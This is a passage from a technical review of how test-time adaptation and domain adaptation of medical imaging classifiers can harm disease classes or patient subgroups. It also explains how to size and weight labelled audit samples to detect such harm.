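Without target labels, developers have to estimate those weights, for example from the share of people the model flags. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 52% of group B. Solving 0.52 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) gives a prevalence π of 60%, which is correct. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, this method and one that uses the predicted risks gave nearly identical results, and they suggest that 500 unlabelled patients per group are enough.

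Both methods assume that ill people look the same at the two sites. If a new scanner had cut the model's sensitivity to 0.50, the model would flag only 34% of group B, and the same equation would give a prevalence of 34% instead of 60%. The weight for ill people would then be 1.7 when it should be 3. So the correction is least reliable when the scanner and the prevalence both change.

### Normalisation by target batch statistics

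Many networks standardise their internal signals by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, both taken from the source data. A new scanner can shift all the signals. Recomputing both numbers from each batch of target images can undo the shift, but it assumes that each batch has the same mix of classes as the source data.

Suppose a model detects an illness from a single signal that averages 10 in healthy people and 20 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. Half the source patients are ill, so the overall average is 15, and the model flags anyone above the average. The target's scanner adds 6 to every reading, which raises the class averages to 16 for healthy people and 26 for ill people.

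| Average that the model subtracts | Healthy people flagged | Ill people missed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (source, no adaptation) | 69% | almost none |
| 21 (target batch, 50% ill) | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 17 (target batch, 10% ill) | 31% | almost none |
| 25 (target batch, 90% ill) | almost none | 31% |

The method removes the scanner's effect completely when the batch has equal numbers from each class. If one class is larger, the batch average shifts towards it and moves the decision boundary in the same direction, so the model misclassifies many members of that class. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation changes the scale but not which cases fall above the average.

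*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) found this relation in real images, though of plants. Across three data sets, recomputing the statistics tended to do more harm where the disease mix differed more between source and target (rank correlation 0.62). The deepest of the three networks, which standardises its signals at about 53 points, got worse on every transfer, but with only three networks, depth may not be the reason.

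### Blood cells in realistic proportions

The most detailed medical test is *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026). It studies the recognition of white blood cells, whose proportions doctors use in diagnosis. Sharma and Tapadiva left 15 pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into an embedding) unchanged and trained a simple classifier for each to tell five cell types apart, using a source data set of 10,298 images. They then tested each classifier on three data sets from other laboratories and equipment, for a total of four acquisition domains. They scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the average of the five types' F1 scores, which counts a rare type as much as a common one.

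Every encoder scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on unseen source images. On the other data sets, the scores fell by 34% to 72% and the ranking changed. DinoBloom-L, a large model built for blood cells, ranked first on the source images but tenth of 15 on the data set that differed most. Performance fell far more for some cell types than for others. On that data set, a smaller DinoBloom model recognised only 16% of lymphocytes and labelled 57% of them as neutrophils, the most common type in normal adult blood. A general-purpose encoder recognised 82% of the same lymphocytes.

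Sharma and Tapadiva next tried to repair the damage without labels. They drew batches of 400 cells in six different mixes from each of three target data sets, giving 18 scenarios. One mix had equal numbers of each cell type. Another approximated normal blood, with 62% neutrophils, 30% lymphocytes and 1% basophils, and a third had 80% neutrophils, as might occur with an infection. Standardising the embeddings with whole-batch statistics helped when the mix was equal, but it lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.07 in the normal blood mix and 0.08 in the neutrophil-heavy one.

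| Method | Mean change in macro-F1 | Worst scenario | Scenarios made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising by the whole batch | +0.032 | −0.112 | 6 of 18 |
| Training for predictions that are confident and evenly spread over the types | −0.029 | −0.265 | 10 of 18 |
| Correcting predictions for the estimated cell mix | −0.035 | −0.051 | 18 of 18 |
| Class-balanced standardising | +0.059 | +0.007 | 0 of 18 |

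A developer who tested whole-batch standardising only on equal mixes, or who looked only at its mean, would have adopted it. The third row uses the estimate from the share flagged, extended to five classes. This estimate failed everywhere because the scanner had changed the images as well as the mix.

The last method replaces the batch average with a balanced one. The unadapted classifier assigns each cell a provisional type. The method then averages the embeddings within each type and takes the unweighted average of those averages, so 300 neutrophils have no more influence than five basophils. If the provisional labels were right, the method would subtract 21 in the one-signal example, halfway between 16 and 26, whatever share of the batch was ill.

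The provisional cell types are often wrong, which limits the method. With the true cell types, the mean gain would have been 0.098. The table also averages over encoders, which hides some losses. Of the 270 combinations of encoder and scenario, 29 got worse, by up to 0.09, and 15 of these used encoders from the DinoBloom family. Small batches are riskier. Sharma and Tapadiva recommend at least 32 cells, but at that size the method worsened results for about a third of the batches with a normal blood mix. When lymphocytes were scarce but the other types fairly common, plain whole-batch standardising gained more than this method.

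Choosing a model without labels had the same problem. One statistic, which favours encoders whose predictions vary, picked the best encoder when the cell types were equally mixed. In skewed mixes, its choice scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best available, because a good encoder should give mostly one answer when most cells are of one type, and the statistic counts that against it.

Calibration was also much worse on the targets. Sharma and Tapadiva measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. It was 0.004 on the source and 0.35 on the targets. An error of 0.35 could mean that the classifier was 90% confident but right 55% of the time. Class-balanced standardising reduced the error only to 0.29.

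Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the classifier's raw scores by one number to make it more or less confident. When Sharma and Tapadiva fitted that number on source images, it was close to 1 because the classifier was already well calibrated there, and the target error only fell to 0.32. Fitting it on 16 labelled target images reduced the error to 0.10, and using 32 reduced it to 0.09, a much larger improvement than any label-free method achieved.

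The cell mixes were realistic but artificial, since Sharma and Tapadiva made them by resampling existing images. DinoBloom's developers had trained it on all three target data sets, so its results do not cleanly show how it would perform on unfamiliar data. The data sets do not identify patients consistently, so the study could not show whose diagnoses would have changed.

### Entropy minimisation

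Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For predicted probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With natural logarithms and two classes, entropy is 0.69 for a 50:50 prediction, 0.33 for 90:10 and zero for complete certainty. Entropy minimisation uses the network to predict the classes of a batch of target images, calculates the average entropy of those predictions, and adjusts the network to reduce it before the next batch arrives. The usual version, Tent, adjusts only the scale and offset of the network's standardised signals. The final classifier and its boundary between the classes stay fixed.

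Entropy minimisation relies on confident predictions tending to be correct. But the quickest way to make a prediction more confident is to move the image further from the decision boundary, on whichever side it already lies. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a bias that exists before adaptation. A new scanner or stain moves some tumour images across the boundary into the region for normal tissue. Entropy minimisation then pushes those images deeper into that region. Similar images move with them, because the adjustments affect the whole network. The next batch therefore starts with more images on the wrong side, and the process repeats.

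Nielen and colleagues tested this on Camelyon, a collection of small images from lymph-node slides at five hospitals. Half of the images show breast cancer. The team trained a network on images from hospital 2 and adapted it to two other hospitals.

| Target | True share with tumour | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

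At hospital 4, adaptation brought the predicted share of tumour images closer to the true share. At hospital 5, the adapted model missed every tumour image. The unadapted model must already have missed at least 70% of them, because it labelled only 15% of all images as tumour.

Averaged over all 20 pairs of hospitals, Tent raised the mean of sensitivity and specificity from 87.4% to 87.9%, even though it reduced the model to chance on a substantial fraction of the pairs. Mean AUROC did fall, from 0.970 to 0.939, because Tent makes the model confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. A running average over the incoming cases can also look acceptable if the model collapses late, so Nielen and colleagues evaluated the final adapted model on held-out images.

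The collapse doesn't always happen. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) ran test-time methods 2,958 times on two collections of tissue images, one of them from the same five Camelyon hospitals. Tent changed AUROC by only 0.001 on average. But that average covers five kinds of network and several hospitals, so it could hide failures like the one at hospital 5.

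### The reweighting fix and its assumption

To break the feedback loop, Nielen and colleagues weight the entropy of each image by

1 / (number of classes × share of images predicted to be in the same class)

At hospital 5, where the model initially labels 85% of the images normal and 15% tumour, each image labelled normal gets a weight of 0.59 and each image labelled tumour gets 3.33. The two predicted classes then contribute equally to the adjustment, so it can no longer pull the smaller class into the larger one. With this weighting, the average of sensitivity and specificity on Camelyon reached 96.5%, and adaptation did not collapse for any pair of hospitals.

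Equal contributions suit Camelyon because its classes are equal in size, but cancer is much rarer in a screening programme. Suppose 2% of the people screened have cancer and the model correctly labels 2% of the images as cancer. Each of those images gets a weight of 25 and every other image gets 0.51. If the model mistook a healthy person's image for cancer, that image would have 49 times as much influence as a healthy person's image it classified correctly. The weights therefore make the adjustment very sensitive to a few mistakes, though they do not force the model to label half the images as cancer.

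The evidence is mixed on whether the fix works when classes are unequal in size. Of the four medical collections Nielen and colleagues used, only Camelyon is balanced. In mammography, where one class outnumbers the other by up to five to one, the fix improved balanced accuracy (the average share correct in each class) from 59.4% to 62.7% with one type of network. In brain tumour scans, where the ratio reaches 28 to one, it raised balanced accuracy from 42.9% to 44.0% with one network and lowered it from 37.2% to 36.5% with another. Nielen and colleagues attribute the weak result to a poor source model, trained on few scans. That may be right, since the other methods also gained little there, but it is still unclear how well the fix works when a disease is rare. It worked well on everyday photographs with artificial corruption and severe imbalance.

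The method in the second row of the blood-cell table makes a stronger form of the same assumption. It rewards predictions for being evenly spread over the cell types, and it did the most damage in any single scenario.

Another approach gives less weight to doubtful predictions. *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes small random changes to the final classifier and reduces the weight of any prediction that changes as a result. This improved accuracy and calibration on everyday images. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that stable predictions are more likely to be right. If a shift has moved a whole group's images far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, their predictions will be stable but wrong.

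### Pseudo-labelling

In pseudo-labelling, the developer runs the model on the target cases, keeps the predictions above some level of confidence, trains the model on them as though they were verified diagnoses, and repeats. The model also learns any errors that pass the confidence filter.

The confidence filter can disadvantage a group. Suppose the target has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and the model is less confident in group B because it saw few such patients in the source data. In group A, 600 predictions pass the filter and 570 of them are right. In group B, 20 pass and 14 are right. Group B makes up 10% of the patients but supplies only 3% of the training labels, and 30% of those labels are wrong, compared with 5% in group A. The next round of training will probably favor group A even more.

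Bahumanya and colleagues tested a related method called T3A, which leaves the network unchanged, builds a template for each class from confident predictions, and classifies each new image by comparing it with the templates. On average, T3A lowered AUROC by 0.134 and raised expected calibration error by 0.199, by far the largest losses among the methods they compared. In 20 of its runs, AUROC moved by less than 0.02 while calibration error rose by more than 0.05, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the worse calibration. The same pattern occurred in 31 runs of a method that pushes similar images towards the same prediction.

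### Supervised fine-tuning on data from one main group

Target labels remove the need for a substitute, but fine-tuning normally minimises the average loss over the labelled patients, which depends mostly on the larger group. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, and each patient's loss is the squared distance between that number and the best value for the patient's group. The best value is 10 for group A and 20 for group B, and the model starts at 14. If 90% of the local patients belong to group A, the average loss is lowest at 11, so fine-tuning moves the model further from group B's best value.

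| | Loss at 14 (before) | Loss at 11 (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 | 1 |
| Group B | 36 | 81 |
| Average | 18 | 9 |

Fine-tuning halves the average loss but more than doubles group B's loss. The same trade-off can occur when a hospital fits a single recalibration to all its patients.

The conflict is less strict in a large network, whose millions of adjustable numbers may be able to suit both groups. Sharma and Tapadiva fine-tuned one encoder on each target data set in turn. Training on cells photographed with a smartphone improved results on all three data sets, but it raised macro-F1 by 0.32 on the smartphone images and by only 0.10 and 0.06 on the other two. The gaps narrowed because the smartphone images had started with the lowest score. Equally uneven gains would widen a gap if the favoured data set had started ahead. The gains were not always uneven in this way, as training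 on one of the other data sets helped the smartphone images just as much as its own images. In a hospital with two scanners, the labelled images may all come from the busier one. The hospital's tests would then show larger gains than patients scanned on the other machine would see.

### From classes of cases to groups of patients

Most of these failures concern classes such as tumour and normal tissue, types of blood cell, and leaf diseases. The studies did not divide patients by age, sex or ethnicity, so they show that adaptation can suppress a class, but not that it has harmed a particular group of patients. The two-group case and the fine-tuning example are calculations.

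*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives direct evidence that adaptation can raise average accuracy and harm a group, using Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs. Each group in Waterbirds pairs a type of bird with a background, and waterbirds on land form a small, difficult group. Without adaptation, average accuracy was 92.1% and worst-group accuracy was 70.9%. MEMO, which minimises the entropy of the combined prediction for several altered copies of an image, raised the average to 92.5% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 64.7%. Recomputed batch statistics and Tent lowered both figures. Two other methods raised both, so test-time adaptation does not always harm the worst group. Comparisons of real patient groups before and after adaptation are scarcer, and their results vary.

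In the simplest case, a class failure becomes a group failure because the class is more common in one group. In the two-group case, if adaptation made the model miss half of the ill people in each group, it would miss 40 of the 800 people in group A and 60 of the 200 in group B. Sensitivity would be equal in the two groups, but the proportion of people with a missed diagnosis would be six times as high in group B.

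Sensitivity itself can differ between groups if they have different forms of the disease. The label "tumour" may cover several subtypes, and a new scanner may shift only one of them across the decision boundary. Entropy minimisation or pseudo-labelling would then reinforce the error for that subtype, and so for the patients who have it most often. The same can happen when the disease does not differ between groups, if older equipment or denser tissue puts one group's images closer to the boundary.

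Normalisation can also harm a group because it makes a patient's result depend on who else is in the batch. In the one-signal example, if two clinics send their scans in separate batches, the model flags 31% of healthy people at a screening clinic where 10% of patients are ill, but about 0.1% at a referral clinic where 60% are ill and the batch average is 22. If the clinics serve different communities, healthy people in one community will face a much higher risk of a false alarm than those in the other, even when their scans are identical.

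In Gupta and colleagues' chest X-ray model, the early layers of the network encoded race most weakly but produced the largest performance gaps between subgroups. Using features that reveal less about a patient's group is therefore not a reliable safeguard. How well a classifier can identify the group from the features is a poor guide to who will get worse predictions.

Before any labels arrive, an auditor can compare the share of people flagged in each group, before and after adaptation, with what doctors know about prevalence in that group. In the two-group case, a flagged share of 20% in a group with about 60% prevalence would reveal the problem. But a model can flag the right share of a group and still flag the wrong people, and only target labels can rule that out.

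## Collecting labelled target cases in every subgroup

Target labels take time and work to collect, because someone has to reread each scan, wait for a biopsy result or follow the patient for months. Before labelling starts, auditors should therefore choose which groups to compare. A group that nobody planned for usually has too few labelled cases, and often the data have no field that identifies it.

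### Which groups to define

Researchers mostly define groups by demographics. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Ninety per cent used demographic groups, mainly sex, race and age. Socioeconomic groups such as type of insurance were used in 19%, clinical ones such as tumour size in 14%, and the scanner or hospital in 5%. None used disability. The studies came from searching one database for the phrase "bias mitigation", so the shares may differ elsewhere. The 5% is still worrying for anyone auditing an adapted model, because models are often adapted to work with a new scanner.

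The same team asked patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care who might be harmed by three prediction tools, and identified 11 groups. For a tool that predicts which blood tests will be stable enough to skip, a clinician mentioned people on dialysis, whose results fluctuate. For a tool that looks for thickened heart muscle in electrocardiograms, a developer mentioned young Black athletes, whose healthy recordings can resemble the disease. For a tool that predicts readmission, a patient mentioned people with limited English, a group that appeared in none of the 73 studies. The interviews were an easy way to find out which groups to test the tools on, though they did not measure whether the tools did worse for those groups.

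Equipment and image view can matter more than demographics. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 48% for men and 46% for women, but it was 59% when the beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart's outline. Groups also overlap, so a gap found by comparing one attribute may come from another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* therefore adjusts for several attributes at once in mammography. It found that architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance of the breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after accounting for breast density, race and age.

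Combinations of attributes need their own check. In Roller and colleagues' model of deaths in intensive care, the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of positive predictive value across all sensitivities) was 0.61 overall, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Differences in death rates may explain part of this drop, because the measure falls when deaths are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients.

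The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three scanners give 120 full combinations, or 359 subgroups if each attribute can also be left out. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a statistical toolbox that limits this number by letting the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. That is sensible, but the auditor should list the groups that the minimum size excludes, since they often have the least training data.

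### Subtypes hidden inside one label

Some subgroups are hidden because one label covers several forms of a disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification. Its best-known example is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays with an overall AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and found that many lacked a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

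About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly measured performance on patients who had already been treated. The model did much worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. This gap also matters when a model is moved to another hospital, because a target hospital that X-rays more patients before treatment will have more of these hard cases.

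A second model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but its sensitivity was 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% for the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, about seven of the twelve fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up 13% of the total.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subtypes. Specialists can list them in advance and label them in the test data, but this covers only the subtypes they think of. Specialists can also review the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare subtype. The third way is to have software group similar images into clusters, so that the auditor can compare error rates between them. In the pneumothorax data, clustering produced a high-error group in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. Clustering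 failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where the clusters contained nearly the same mix of subtypes.

Bissoto and colleagues used clustering to find 15 groups in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes. Sensitivity was just 10% in one cluster, where heavier men were overrepresented.

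Some of the wider range is probably a product of the clustering method, which used the model's own predictions as well as the images. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted of cases the model nearly always called positive (sensitivity 98%, specificity 2%), and any method that groups patients by their predictions will tend to produce groups like that. Several other groups matched no recorded attribute, so a doctor would not know which patients to worry about. Clustering is best used to identify groups where the model may perform poorly, which then need to be confirmed on labelled cases that were not used to find them.

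### When race or another attribute is not recorded

The data often do not record the attribute that defines a subgroup. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking the relevant subsets in the test data, which means collecting the attributes along with the images. An audit sample is small enough for this. A hospital that has not recorded ethnicity for all its patients can still collect it, with consent, from the few hundred whose cases it is about to label.

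Where that is impossible, other records may help. Mahamadou and colleagues suggest that hospitals record interpreter use, preferred language, housing stability and insurance type. These are worth testing in their own right, but an auditor should not present them as measures of race.

A third option is to estimate the attribute from the image. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, train classifiers to predict attributes such as age band, sex and image quality, then use a small set of cases with recorded attributes to correct the classifiers' probabilities. They do not assume that the image reveals the true attribute, and errors in it usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in group A and 60% in group B, the groups have equal numbers of ill patients, and the classifier assigns 80% of each group correctly. The measured sensitivities will be 84% and 66%, so a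 gap of 30 points looks like 18. (This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the diagnostic model's. If poor images confuse both, the distortion could go either way.)

Patients with a missing attribute should form their own group. In Roller and colleagues' emergency data, sensitivity for the most urgent category was 86% overall but 67% for patients whose age was missing. Dropping incomplete records would have removed these patients from the audit.

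### How many ill patients a group needs

Sensitivity depends only on ill people, so a group of 1,000 with 50 ill members provides 50 cases for measuring it. As Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out, the effective sample size when comparing missed cases between two groups is the number of ill people in the smaller one. For a measured sensitivity s and n ill patients, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

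s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With s = 0.80 and n = 50, the margin is 0.11. A margin of 0.05 requires n = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 246 ill patients. If 5% of the group are ill, the auditor has to label about 4,900 people to find them. Higher sensitivity and prevalence reduce that number. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example with an expected sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 20%, where 692 patients are enough for the same margin.

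The approximation is unreliable in small groups. If a model catches all five ill patients in a group, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. Bissoto and colleagues and Sutariya and Petersen both use the Wilson interval, and the intervals below are also Wilson intervals.

| Ill patients in the group | 95% interval if measured sensitivity is 80% | People to label at 20% prevalence | People to label at 5% prevalence |
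|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 50 | 200 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 246 | 75% to 85% | 1,230 | 4,920 |

Published tables can replace the calculation, but they do not all define precision in the same way. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* uses the full width of the interval, so its width of 0.1 corresponds to a margin of about 0.05 here. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley recommends tailoring the calculation to the model and setting rather than using a rule of thumb. The calculation should also cover every measure the auditor intends to report, since calibration has its own sample size requirements.

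Data sets that look large can fall well short of these numbers. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses a data set on kidney injury with 20,413 participants, of whom 508 were Asian. One standard calculation recommends a minimum of 511 participants for developing the model. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian participants, only some of whom would have the outcome.

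### Testing the same patients before and after adaptation

An auditor who runs both versions of a model on the same patients can detect a change with fewer labels. The difference between the versions comes only from discordant patients, whom one version catches and the other misses.

Take 100 ill patients from one group. The original model caught 80 of them and the adapted model catches 72.

| | Adapted model catches | Adapted model misses |
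|---|---|---|
| Original model caught | 70 | 10 |
| Original model missed | 2 | 18 |

Of the 12 discordant patients, adaptation harmed 10 and helped 2. If adaptation had no real effect on sensitivity, each discordant patient would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be about 0.04. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A test that treated the 80 and the 72 as results from two separate sets of patients would give a p-value of 0.19, and the auditor might conclude that adaptation had not changed sensitivity.

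The advantage depends on how often the two versions disagree. With 20 patients harmed and 12 helped, sensitivity would fall by the same eight points, but the p-value would be 0.22. Planning a paired study therefore requires a guess at the share of patients the versions will classify differently, and *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses separate values of this share for ill and healthy people. An auditor can estimate it roughly before any labelling by counting the disagreements in the group.

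An auditor cannot pair cases when comparing two groups, because the groups contain different people. The auditor needs about 290 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 70% in one and 80% in the other. A modest audit can therefore often show that adaptation made the model worse for a group, but not whether the model now performs worse on that group than on the others.

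### The problem of many comparisons

With ten independent groups and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05 is 40%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of ten with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The p-value of 0.04 in the example would fail if it were the smallest of the ten.

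Auditors can limit the number of tests by choosing a few groups in advance, based on the shift analysis and the adaptation method's known weaknesses, and treating all other comparisons as exploratory. Comparing each group with the remaining patients instead of pairwise also helps, since 15 groups then need 15 tests rather than 105. If an unplanned comparison looks alarming, the auditor can label new cases from that group and repeat the test on them.

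Correction reduces false alarms but also makes real harm harder to detect, and a test may already have little chance of detecting harm in a small group. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test found a planted gap of 0.15 in about 95% of runs when the subgroup size was 120, but in only 9% when it was 5. Roy and colleagues list three explanations for an audit that finds no gap: there is none, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. The reported result is the same in each case, so the auditor should also report the smallest gap the test could reliably have found.

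### Choosing an adapted model without labels

Given these numbers, a method that needed no target labels would be very attractive. Developers who use unsupervised domain adaptation already use such scores to choose between candidate models. Some scores measure prediction confidence on target data, some measure errors on source data, and others combine several signals.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, ran the most thorough test of these scores in medical imaging. They tested 11 transfers between data sets: five for Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, four for pneumonia on chest X-rays and two for glaucoma between two types of retinal image. They ran ten adaptation algorithms at three strengths and saved each model at 50 points during training, which gave about 1,500 candidates per transfer and over 80,000 trained models including repeated runs.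 They then used 13 label-free scores to select from the candidates, and used the target labels to measure the selected models' balanced accuracy.

The pool usually contained a good model. The best candidate averaged 84.5% and in every transfer beat the best model trained on source data alone. Models trained directly on target labels averaged 87.5%.

The scores often failed to identify the best candidate. Even with the best score for each transfer, the chosen model fell 6.4 points short of that candidate on average, and 10.6 points short in a transfer to children's chest X-rays. A hospital without target labels would do worse, because it couldn't tell which score was best. One score ranked the candidates from a single algorithm fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.57 with true accuracy), but the correlation dropped to −0.04 for the leading candidates from all the algorithms together.

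Some of the chosen models performed worse than unadapted ones. One score rewards predictions that are confident and evenly divided between the classes. In a transfer between two brain-scan collections, the adapted model with the best score had an accuracy of 70.6%, whereas the unadapted model with the best score reached 79.0%. Only 85 of the 516 people in the target collection had Alzheimer's disease, so rewarding an even division may have led to a poor choice, as a similar reward did with the blood cells. A score that rewards confidence alone did worse still. In three of the brain-scan transfers, the models chosen with it had an accuracy of 50.0%, which a model would get by giving everyone the same diagnosis.

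The gap may be somewhat overstated for brain scans. Xiong and colleagues picked the best of 1,500 candidates using the same hundred or so scans that they used to measure its performance, so chance probably made it look slightly better than it was. Chance matters less in the chest X-ray collections, which contain thousands of images and showed the largest gap.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) combined the scores in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. They used each score to select one model from each algorithm, averaged the selected models' predictions, and chose the candidate that agreed most with that average. Over seven transfers, this reduced the gap to the best candidate to 6.4 points, from 9.3 when the best single score was used throughout. But if most of the selected models make the same mistake on a small group, a candidate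 that gets the group right will be penalized for disagreeing with the average.

### What a small labelling budget recovers

In the larger study, Xiong and colleagues also tried using a few target labels to choose the model. They labelled between 5 and 25 brain scans, or between 1% and 5% of the other images, and picked the candidate with the highest accuracy on them.

| How the model was chosen | Mean balanced accuracy |
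|---|---|
| Smallest labelling budget | 74.8% |
| Averaging the predictions of models chosen by all the scores | 78.0% |
| Best label-free score for each transfer, known only in hindsight | 78.2% |
| Largest labelling budget | 79.5% |
| Best candidate | 84.5% |

The largest budget recovered about a fifth of the gap between the best score and the best candidate. Averaging predictions did about as well as the best score and didn't require knowing which score was best, but it was unreliable. In one chest X-ray transfer, it reached only 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best score.

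Xiong and colleagues report all these results as averages over whole data sets, with none by subgroup, and a labelled sample of this size would be of little use for subgroups. Among 100 randomly chosen patients, about 10 come from a group that makes up 10% of the population. If the disease affects 10% of that group, the auditor can expect only one ill person from it for measuring sensitivity, and has a 35% chance of getting none. At 5% prevalence, the chance of getting none is 60%. The choice of model will depend largely on the other 90 patients.

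Labelling more patients at random may only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), which deals with AI regulation in general, considers a system that fails in 15% of cases from one subgroup and 2% of all others, when the permitted rate is 5%. If the subgroup makes up 1% of cases, a random audit of 400 cases has an 85% chance of approving the system, and an audit of 1,600 is practically certain to approve it, because the average failure rate is within the limit. An auditor would need 31,200 randomly chosen cases to give an acceptable subgroup of that size an 80% chance of passing its own test.

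### Targeted sampling and its correction by weights

The alternative is to choose more of the labelled cases from small groups. For their chest X-ray test set, Sutariya and Petersen sampled 35 positive cases of each of 11 labels from each of the five largest racial groups, or every positive case if a group had fewer than 35. Many patients had several labels, so 1,757 images were enough. But with 35 positive cases, a sensitivity of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so only large gaps between groups can be detected.

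A sample like this no longer resembles the target population, so overall figures need weights. Each labelled person's weight is the number of people they represent, which is 1 divided by their chance of selection. Suppose the target population has 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and the auditor labels 500 from each. Each person from group A then has a weight of 18, and each person from group B has a weight of 2. If the model is right for 85% of A and 70% of B, the unweighted accuracy is 77.5%, but the correct figure for this population is the weighted accuracy of 83.5%. The unequal weights make the overall figure only about as precise as one from 610 randomly chosen people instead of 1,000, but group B has 500 labelled people when a random sample would have included about 100.

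Sampling by group does not guarantee enough ill patients, because nobody knows who is ill until the labels arrive. The auditor can find more of them by labelling more of the patients the model considers high-risk, but must then weight the results within each group too. Say the model flags 100 of the 1,000 people in group B. The auditor labels all 100 and finds 40 ill, then labels 300 of the 900 unflagged people at random and finds 5 ill. Each of those 300 represents three unflagged people, so the model missed an estimated 15 ill people, and its sensitivity is about 73% (40/55), not the 89% (40/45) that the unweighted counts give.

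| | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Weighted | 40 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 73% |

Without the weights, the audit would have left out two thirds of the missed patients. The corrected figure is also unstable, since one more ill person among the 300 would lower it to 69%. If the auditor labels only flagged patients, weighting cannot correct the estimate, because unflagged patients have no chance of selection and so receive no weight. Estimated sensitivity would then be 100% however many ill people the model missed.

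When hospital records already contain the true diagnosis, sampling cases by it leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged but distorts positive predictive value, which depends on prevalence. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* describes a test set in which 48.8% of cases had the disease, far more than in real screening. The researchers left the set unbalanced to keep enough images.

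To find out whether adaptation harmed a group, the most useful patients to label are those on whom the original and adapted models disagree. If the models disagree about 60 of the 1,000 people in group B, labelling those 60 identifies every ill person whom adaptation newly missed or newly caught. It doesn't identify ill people whom both models miss, so the auditor still needs to label a random sample of the other 940 to estimate sensitivity.

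The audit should exclude labelled cases that were used to train or choose the adapted model. A model chosen from 1,500 candidates scored best partly because it happened to fit the cases used to choose it, so it would perform better on them than on new patients.

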